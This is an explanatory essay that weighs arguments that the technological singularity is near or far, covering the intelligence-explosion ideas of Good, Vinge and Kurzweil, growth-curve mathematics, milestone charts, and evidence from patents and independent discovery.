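# Is the Technological Singularity Far Off? Arguments from Evolution, Technology Trends and AI Feedback Loops

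## What the singularity means, and three ways it can be far

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to foresee or steer. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence (AI), because once machines can design other machines, the speed of human thought would no longer limit progress. Writers have expected something like this since the 1960s, and sceptics have long disputed it. The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "singularity" and "far off" each have several meanings.

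### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, about his friend, a mathematician who also worked on early electronic computing. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Later writers have printed this sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. It doesn't mention thinking machines. It describes a break in history, after which the old patterns are no longer a guide.

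The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a few per cent more. The baby Newton machine would be educated, including in how it was itself built, and set to work on a successor that is "far more economical and larger". Good thought science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had.

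Three years later, Good condensed this into the argument that people still quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably out of vast artificial neural circuitry, and machines to design all the later ones. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit.

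Good's premises lead to a better machine, and perhaps a better one after that, but they don't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives a counterexample where each generation improves by half as much as the one before. A machine that starts at 100 and goes to 150, 175 and 187.5 can keep improving forever without reaching 200. Good himself allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and he thought it "odds on", though not certain, that it has none.

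Two terms distinguish these cases. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. An intelligence explosion is RSI that speeds up with each round and soon carries AI far beyond human ability. Walsh's machine undergoes RSI but not an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned "the Singularity" into a proper name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) accepted Good's runaway but emphasized the limits of what people can know, describing the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered greater-than-human intelligence its essence, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Besides computers, Vinge considered other ways such intelligence could arise, including networks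 that "wake up", people working in very close union with computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the word to its largest audience and changed its meaning again. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so rapidly that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this to a steady exponential trend that he traces back through biological evolution. He expects the trend to carry machines past human brainpower while people merge with them. He says the growth rates will stay finite, but the steep part of the curve will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

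Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, treated these as separate schools of thought and complained that people mash them together. Their modest forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's smooth curve through the arrival of superhuman AI must reject Vinge's claim that nobody can see past that arrival. They must also reject Good's explosion, since minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to a schedule that human engineers set. Evidence for Kurzweil's curve is therefore not evidence for Good's explosion, and may count against it.

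### What "far" can mean

A person who calls the singularity far off may mean that its starting date is decades away. Vinge held this view in 1993, when he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, between twelve and thirty-seven years later. Although he put the start that far away, he thought the change would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far, and he asked what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. Claims about the date also become outdated as time passes, and the end of Vinge's range is now little more than four years away.

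"Far" can also mean that the process will be slow once it starts. Writers call the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it, fast or slow depending on its length. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has predicted a slow takeoff and still thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. Even a takeoff lasting a few years would be abrupt by any ordinary standard. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years.

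For the most thorough sceptics, "far" means that there will be no intelligence explosion at all. Walsh is one of them, although in 2016 he expected machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years. He thinks such machines might arrive because human programmers worked hard for every step. In his view, Good's followers confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning, which people find slow and painful even though they are good at doing tasks. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection to the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He finds the growth assumptions behind it poorly supported.

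Defenders of the idea can separate the claims too. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and then argue separately that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow. The separation matters because evidence can bear on one claim without affecting the others. If AI systems improve faster than forecasters expected, human-level AI moves closer, but its successors might still improve slowly. If chip factories take years to build, takeoff may be slower, but it need not start later.

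### Three kinds of growth

Most of these disagreements are about the shape of a curve, and three shapes cover most of the ground.

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, so every doubling takes the same time. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, compares savings with computing power. A savings account at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, while computing power under Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in chips, doubles in 18 months. Both grow exponentially, but only the growth in computing power has changed the world.

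In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Hutter quotes a well-known illustration by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

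Logistic growth, or the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. The table compares worked examples of the three, each starting at 1 and first doubling in about two years.

| Curve | Growth rule | Example (t in years) | Successive doubling times, in years | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = gx | x = 2^(t/2) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Grows for ever, always finite |
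| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | x = 4/(4 − t) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | Infinite at t = 4 |
| Logistic | dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K) | x = 100/(1 + 99 · 2^(−t/2)) | 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.8, then no more | Levels off at K = 100 |

Of the three, only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity, a point where the function has no finite value. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which is finite at every date. Felten adds that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero. They must also shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Kurzweil sometimes describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. On one such curve, x = 2^(2^t), successive doublings take 1 year, then 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 and so on towards zero, but the sum of these times is infinite, so the curve is finite at every date.

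No physical quantity will do this for long, and Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a strict singularity. A hyperbola can still describe growth before physical limits slow it. Felten doubted even that, saying that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano objected in the comments under the post that population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%, with doubling times of roughly 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. He granted that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. Whether growth looks exponential or faster therefore depends on the period plotted.

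An exponential curve also has no "knee", although popular accounts give it one. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching this stage, at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. But moving along the curve by one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the scale of the vertical axis, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape. If the chart is redrawn to cover twice as many years, the bend appears at a later date and the old bend looks flat. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line.

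Kurzweil's own parable shows what the knee is really tracking. Lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The pads grew at the same rate throughout; what made the last week special was the size of the lake. Likewise a steady exponential in computing power has no special date of its own, although the date when it passes a human brain may matter a great deal for other reasons. (The lake also stops the pads, so their full curve is logistic.)

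An early S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. In the table, the logistic doubling times barely change over the first four doublings, while the quantity grows sixteenfold. A quantity that has doubled steadily may therefore be close to a ceiling, so a forecaster who extends the trend needs some reason beyond the fit to past data. A single shortening of the doubling time could be the start of a hyperbola, or just a move from one exponential to a faster one.

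The choice of quantity to plot also matters. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten observed that the strength of chess programs, on the standard rating scale, rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, Good's loop would barely speed up. Felten thought this was plausible but did not claim to know it. Walsh's caution about measurement is a problem for both sides, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

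### How AI systems get better today

Good imagined a machine that understands its own design and designs a successor. Today's leading AI systems, by contrast, are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. A training program repeatedly gives the network examples or problems, checks its output, and adjusts the numbers to make the next output slightly better.

Developers can improve the result by using more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running a system. More or better chips provide more compute, which allows a larger network and longer training. Developers can also find better algorithms, such as a new network design or training method that reaches the same performance with less calculation. Good's phrase "more economical and larger" covers both routes. Developers also need data, including text, images, human judgements,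 and problems whose answers a computer can check. They need experiments too, because nobody can tell from theory alone which changes will help. They try ideas in small training runs, discard most of them, and combine the rest in a large one. Experiments also use compute, so research and training compete for the same chips.

Walsh wrote in 2016 that recent gains in AI had come largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, and that humans had made every improvement to the learning algorithms. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do this work. They would write training code, propose changes, run and interpret experiments, produce data, and eventually design chips. A system could do all this by working on the next model, as a human researcher does, without altering itself while it runs.

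Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides this work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data, and the delay is the time it takes to train a new model. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI helps make more chips, which involves building new factories and has the longest delays. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last. If better software alone can sustain an explosion, it could start early and move quickly. If more chips are also needed, it has to wait for new factories to be built.

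## The case for near: one accelerating trend from biology to computers

Kurzweil bases his case for a near singularity on evolution, which he thinks has been speeding up for billions of years, and he treats computers as its continuation. His case doesn't depend on machines that redesign themselves. AI research done by AI would be a new feedback loop, but he sees it as part of one as old as life.

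### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with positive feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods that the next stage uses. DNA gave early life a digital record of what had worked. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, gave later animals a frame on which organs such as the brain could evolve quickly. Brains and hands then let humans make tools, keep a record of them, and use them to make better ones. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), Kurzweil gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand, but now design on workstations that work out many details of the next generation.

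If every stage has better tools than the last, every stage should take less time. Kurzweil counts billions of years for the first cells, tens of millions for the big changes of the Cambrian, millions for the early human line and hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*. The first tools took tens of thousands of years, a major change around the year 1000 took a century or two, and one around 2000 took a few years. He estimates that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, which leads to his best-known claim, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the ten decades bring 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, or 20,460 in total. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000.

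Kurzweil also argues that growth continues when a method of solving a problem, which he calls a paradigm, reaches its limit. He accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019. But in his view people develop a new paradigm as the old one nears its limit, and the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. His evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

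The essay includes a small model of why the doubling time shrinks. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computing. Power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing that people do (dW/dt = bNV). With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, then so does the growth rate of W, and the result is a "double" exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints multiplies two exponents together, which gives slower growth, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

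Growth in this model stays finite at every date, but that depends on power being exactly proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects. If power rose slightly faster, say as W to the power 1.1, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity at a finite date. If it rose as W to the power 0.9, growth under constant spending would be slower than exponential. Computer prices alone can't show which exponent is right, because spending was rising at the same time.

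### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

To get a date from the trend in computing power, Kurzweil compares it with the capacity of the human brain. In 2001 he estimated that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049.

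Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. For the software, he relies mainly on copying the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he claims that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year and expects good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both in place, he expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation, by the end of the 2020s. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, he has repeatedly made the stronger prediction that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029.

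Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by extending the same curve. He projects that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy about 10^26 calculations per second, roughly his estimate for all living human brains combined. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times that capacity annually. He expects the computing power added each year to match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, but doesn't consider that a deep enough change to call the Singularity. The date therefore depends on how much added computing power counts as a rupture, since the curve itself doesn't change in 2045.

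The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument earlier. In articles from the 1970s and in his book *Mind Children* (1988), he extended Moore's law backwards to machines that predate the integrated circuit, and forwards to robots that he expected to develop into new artificial species from around 2030 to 2040. He later estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, he put the brain's computing power at about 10^14 instructions per second.

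Moravec's figure for the brain is 200 times smaller than Kurzweil's, but at one doubling a year this moves the date by only about eight years. It is a strength of the argument that even a large error about the brain changes the date so little. An error about the trend matters much more, because if computing power doubles every two years instead of every year, the remaining progress takes twice as long.

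### The chart of milestones

Data on computer prices go back only a little over a century. To show that the same acceleration reaches back to the origin of life, Kurzweil uses a chart of major events called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, so the chart can show both billions of years and decades.

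The points fall close to a straight line. At one end, life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next milestone, complex cells, came two billion years later. At the other end, the personal computer was about thirty years old when the book came out, and the World Wide Web had followed it by fourteen years. In both cases, the wait for the next event was about half the first event's age. A line with this slope means that the wait is always the same fraction of how long ago the event happened.

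The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as if they were innovations. The ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so a chart of it would look much the same for most of its length. Kurzweil replies that the trend doesn't depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with some scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, which also show the trend.

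The fifteen lists are a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself. They are not fully independent, though, since two are Modis's own. Their compilers also all lived in roughly the same era and were mostly interested in what led to people like them, so Myers's complaint applies to the whole collection. Modis says he kept his distance from believers in the singularity because they sounded unscientific, and he reads his milestones as part of an S-curve.

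A different objection concerns the axes. The blogger Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, generalized the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from 2006 that he reposted twenty years later. He argues that such a line reaches its singularity at the present, whenever someone draws it, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was imminent. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone else would do.)

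Suppose the wait from each event to the next is always half the time from that event to the present, as it roughly is on Kurzweil's chart. The table applies this rule to a chart drawn on January 1, 2000 and to one drawn on January 1, 1800.

| Time before the chart's date | Wait for the next event | Chart drawn in 2000 | Chart drawn in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 500 years | 1000 | 800 |
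| 100 years | 50 years | 1900 | 1700 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 1990 | 1790 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1999 | 1799 |
| 2 weeks | 1 week | December 1999 | December 1799 |

Each chart ends in an infinite burst of events on the day it is drawn, and no such burst happened in 1800. Most of the real events would have formed a straight line in 1800 too. An event 5,200 years before 2000 was 5,000 years old in 1800, which moves it by less than a fiftieth of one tenfold step, and older events move even less. Only events from the last few centuries shift noticeably, and a chart-maker in 1800 would have filled that period with the inventions of the time.

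Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, calls Drum's extension of the trend line "utterly invalid". He says that a straight line can be extended only when time is on an ordinary scale, and that the milestone charts are meant to show that acceleration has happened. He agrees with Kelly that exponential growth looks the same everywhere and that the singularity isn't a discrete event, but he thinks the level the curve has reached is what matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, while the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

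This is mathematically right, but it weakens his case. If the chart cannot be extended, it gives no date. It also doesn't support a fixed ten-year doubling time for progress. Along the line, the rate of new events doubles whenever the distance to the present halves. One doubling took 2,000 years, from 4,000 to 2,000 years ago, and another took ten years, from 20 to 10 years ago. A doubling time of about ten years therefore appears in the last few decades before the chart's date, and on a chart from 1800 it would have appeared in the 1780s. Kurzweil's dates have to depend on the computing trend alone.

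### Hyperbolas and growth modes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in human history but was suspicious of it. *2006*, his essay on 75 years of AI (Schmidhuber, 2007), counts back from about 2040 in lifetimes of roughly eighty years. Writing and the first high civilizations appear 64 lifetimes before that date, and the end of the Cold War half a lifetime before it. Between one event and the next, the time left until 2040 halves, so the intervals add up to a finite total, as they do for a hyperbola. If the pattern continued from 2000, the next events would fall in 2020, 2030, 2035 and so on, until history "converges" around 2040.

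Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. For the invention of writing, that gives a window about a thousand years wide, and it isn't hard to find something important in a period that long. He also admits that he was born in 1963 and would like to see 2040, so he may be noticing the patterns that suit him. He ends the abstract of *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* by asking whether the convergence is a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. It easily could be. A historian who remembers as many events from the last ten years as from the ninety before them, and as many again from the nine hundred before those, will see history converging on the historian's own lifetime, even if important events happened at a constant rate.

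World population avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which events a historian finds memorable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026, when it becomes infinite. For 1960 it gives 2.7 billion people, not far from the true figure of 3 billion, but for 2020 it gives about 26 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, so a pattern that had fitted for two millennia broke down within about a decade of its publication. A common explanation is that more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, until richer families began to have fewer children.

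Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to doubt that any such curve could reach its vertical asymptote. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite. For population, the minimum is the time it takes a child to grow up.

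In Robin Hanson's account of economic history, growth accelerated in jumps rather than along a hyperbola. Between jumps came long periods of ordinary exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. He estimates, using population as a guide for the earliest times, that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since industry. Farming therefore made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a new mode brought another 60-fold speed-up, the economy would double every three months, and a 280-fold speed-up would mean doubling in under three weeks. Hanson suggests that superhuman machine intelligence could trigger such a mode, with doublings taking at most a quarter of a year and possibly only a week.

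Two past jumps are too few to estimate the size of a third, or to show that one will come. But they do undermine the common argument that growth will stay steady because it has been steady for a long time. Someone who extended the farming-era growth curve in 1700 would have had thousands of years of data and still missed the industrial revolution. The jumps also undermine Kurzweil's confidence about dates, since on Hanson's account growth before a jump gives little warning of when the jump will come.

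### Whether a tendency is a law

Some criticisms of the law of accelerating returns misread it. Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Starting from 2000, successive twenty years' worth of progress would then take about 12.6 years, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8. The sum of these intervals has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil wrote that the first interval would take fourteen years and the second only seven. *Appendix L*, by the historian Michael Bess, keeps halving the intervals, which then add up to 28 years, and calls it absurd that progress would become infinite in 2028.

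Bess also says that exponential growth can't be sustained in practice. Kurzweil discusses the usual example, rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until they run out of food. He answers that an evolutionary process draws on the tools each stage provides for the next and on the variety of the environment, and that these resources have no comparable limit. He accepts that physics limits computation but doesn't expect computers to approach those limits this century.

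The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has made a harder objection, that a tendency is not a law. The first four paradigm changes in computing happened on time, but this doesn't guarantee that the next one will. In some technologies, no successor kept the curve going. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s, although Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the law applies to all technology. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that before extending a trend one must check that the paradigms to support it are available and won't saturate. This is good advice, but anyone who follows it is forecasting particular technologies, and the law adds little to the forecast.

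### Evolution as a guide to design

Recent work still argues from evolution to a singularity, though not always by fitting a curve. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, uses evolution as a source of engineering ideas. Erden criticizes today's neural networks because training them on a new task destroys what they learned before, since it adjusts the whole network to suit the new examples without protecting old skills. Developers can mix stored old examples into the new training, but Erden thinks this becomes impractical for a system that has to keep learning throughout its working life.

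Erden compares this weakness to a gap in the Modern Synthesis, the dominant evolutionary theory of the twentieth century, which in Erden's view couldn't explain the modular structure of organisms or their bursts of rapid change. Evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how genes build bodies, filled the gap. Organisms conserve a set of core processes, and evolution often changes only when and where they operate. Growing tissue also produces variation locally and keeps what works, as when a developing brain makes too many connections and then prunes them. A learning system built this way would keep its skills in protected modules, learn by redeploying them, and grow new capacity where it needed it. It could then add each discovery to what it already knew and repeatedly expand its own abilities, which is why Erden calls an AI-driven singularity "a grounded prospect" in the abstract.

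Erden adds a proposed mechanism and a condition to Kurzweil's argument, but no trend line. The condition makes the singularity look further off, because it requires replacing the basic building blocks of current AI, and the only support for the replacement so far is a few early systems. However, recursive self-improvement may not need a network that learns continually. Developers can train each new model on old and new data together, so whatever one system discovers can reach its successor, though each round of retraining takes time and compute.

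## The case for far: technology grows by small inherited steps

Kurzweil and many of his critics both start from evolution but reach opposite conclusions. Kurzweil emphasizes that evolution speeds up, while the critics emphasize that it works by small changes to things that already exist, so nothing complicated appears all at once. If technology grows in the same way, they argue, no AI system will suddenly far surpass the civilization that built it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasters of AI disagree less about the machines than about how technology changes over the long run. Such disagreements are hard to settle, but researchers can check some of the claims against the records inventors leave.

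### How inventions descend from one another

Evolution needs variation, selection and inheritance, and technology has all three. Inventors vary existing designs, users keep the ones that work, and later inventors copy those. The historian George Basalla made this case in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that new artefacts descend from earlier ones. The economist Brian Arthur puts more weight on combination, arguing that inventors make new technologies mainly by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can become a component of later ones. An incandescent lamp, for example, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

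Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, tested this idea on US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it novel. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Youn and colleagues treated these codes as parts that inventors combine. Overall, 77% of patents carry at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but now about 12% do. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and the rest reused an existing one, and these shares hardly changed in two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870 while the number of patents kept growing, so inventors since then have worked almost entirely with existing parts.

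The method probably exaggerates this. When examiners create a new code, they add it to every earlier patent that fits, so a technology they first recognized in 1990 may count as having existed since 1880. A patent with a single code also counts as reuse if that code has appeared alone before, and such patents may make up more than half of the 40%.

Still, the patent figures are better evidence than some of the alternatives because they could have come out differently. The review *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that all of them combined earlier elements. But a patient analyst can break almost anything down into earlier elements, so this finding shows little.

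A finished technology may also depend on more knowledge than any one person has. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion (2026), gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company makes mirrors this smooth, because the skill consists of many small techniques spread among many employees, some of whom don't notice the techniques they use. If a few people could write it all down, he argues, China would already have stolen it or paid them to explain it.

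### How often inventors duplicate one another

If an invention depends mostly on what already exists, several people should often make it at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently at roughly the same time. Their examples include the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with at least six (quoted in Kevin Kelly, 2010). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton, adds that besides the necessary knowledge and tools, a discovery needs enough researchers paying attention to the problem.

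The legal scholar Mark Lemley used this record to argue that the US issues far too many patents. Techdirt's *The Very Basis Of Our Patent System... Is A Myth* (2011) quotes his claim that invention by a single person or group is "exceedingly rare". He adds that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who invented independently rather than copied. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his history. It examines several of his examples, including Edison's light bulb, and concludes that none was a case of nearly simultaneous invention.

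Lists of duplicate inventions can't show how common duplication is, because nobody compiles a matching list of inventions that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and their answers imply a risk of about 2.5% for any one project. Researchers deposit protein structures in a database before publication, and about 2.9% of those structures had more than one team working on them independently. Patents show far less overlap. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the millions of successful applications filed in that period.

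Clancy uses these rates to estimate what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54% to 67%. The estimate treats all ideas alike, but he notes that duplication is more common for ideas that researchers expect to be important.

These numbers support the sceptics' case less than they might expect. Preconditions clearly matter, and several teams may well compete to make the most important discoveries. But if nobody else was close to making the same discovery for most steps, there must be many steps that people could take today but haven't. The number of minds looking for those steps limits progress on them, and AI could increase that number enormously.

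### Intelligence as a property of civilization

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras, used the idea of inherited technology to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quotes much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people, books and tools, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and no writing, and could have done little with that talent.

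No individual could build an AI system from nothing, either. That takes billions of people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years. Chollet thinks a superhuman AI system, like a brilliant person, could contribute to better AI but could not produce it alone. Asking whether future AI systems will be able to develop AI greater than themselves, he answers, "No, no more than any of us can." He adds that civilization has long been improving its own problem-solving through better tools. "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process," he writes, so better brains won't change the pace of improvement much.

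Yudkowsky replies that a single system has already outdone a civilization in at least one field. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations. The program AlphaGo Zero started with none of their games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky also points to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but people dispute whether better brains or culture opened it. Against the claim that brains aren't a bottleneck, he imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, not 1,000, but any speedup would mean that brains are a bottleneck now.

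The thought experiment is a good answer to Chollet's strongest claim, although the factor of 50 is only a guess. AlphaGo Zero is a less general counterexample than Yudkowsky suggests. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can simulate the entire game and learn from the result, but most of what civilization knows how to do isn't like that.

Chollet (2012) had earlier made a mathematical argument in *The Singularity is not coming*. He imagines a new scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort drawn at random from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average over 100 simulations, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

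Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline. He imagines a self-improving AI whose discoveries decline in the same way and whose speed increases in proportion to the impact of what it has found. The speed-up approaches a fixed limit while the discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing computing power, the AI could make steady progress, or do better if that power grew fast enough. He explains the seemingly steady advance of science in the same way, since the number of scientists has grown exponentially while discoveries have become harder.

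However, Chollet's numbers don't show an exponential decline, in which each researcher's result would be the same fraction of the one before. The second researcher collects 39% as much as the first, so the third should collect about 120 points, but collects 246. If each researcher takes the best bargains first, the total impact in this setup is roughly proportional to the square root of the total effort. The total is about 816 points after one researcher, 1,155 after two and 1,414 after three, so the individual contributions are 816, 338 and 259, close to the results of Chollet's simulation.

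The difference changes his conclusions. If effort grows exponentially, total impact in this model also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the available impact. A self-improving AI with no extra computing power would progress at a steady rate over the same range. Progress still ends eventually, because the model has a limited number of discoveries. Chollet recognizes that an infinite supply would change this, and that an AI with enough big discoveries ahead of it could grow exponentially for a while. This is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion would need to last only until AI was far beyond human ability. He did tell readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

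In March 2026, in posts that Smith quotes, Chollet suggested another kind of ceiling. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. Chollet thinks smart people are close to the limit but not quite at it. He agrees that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

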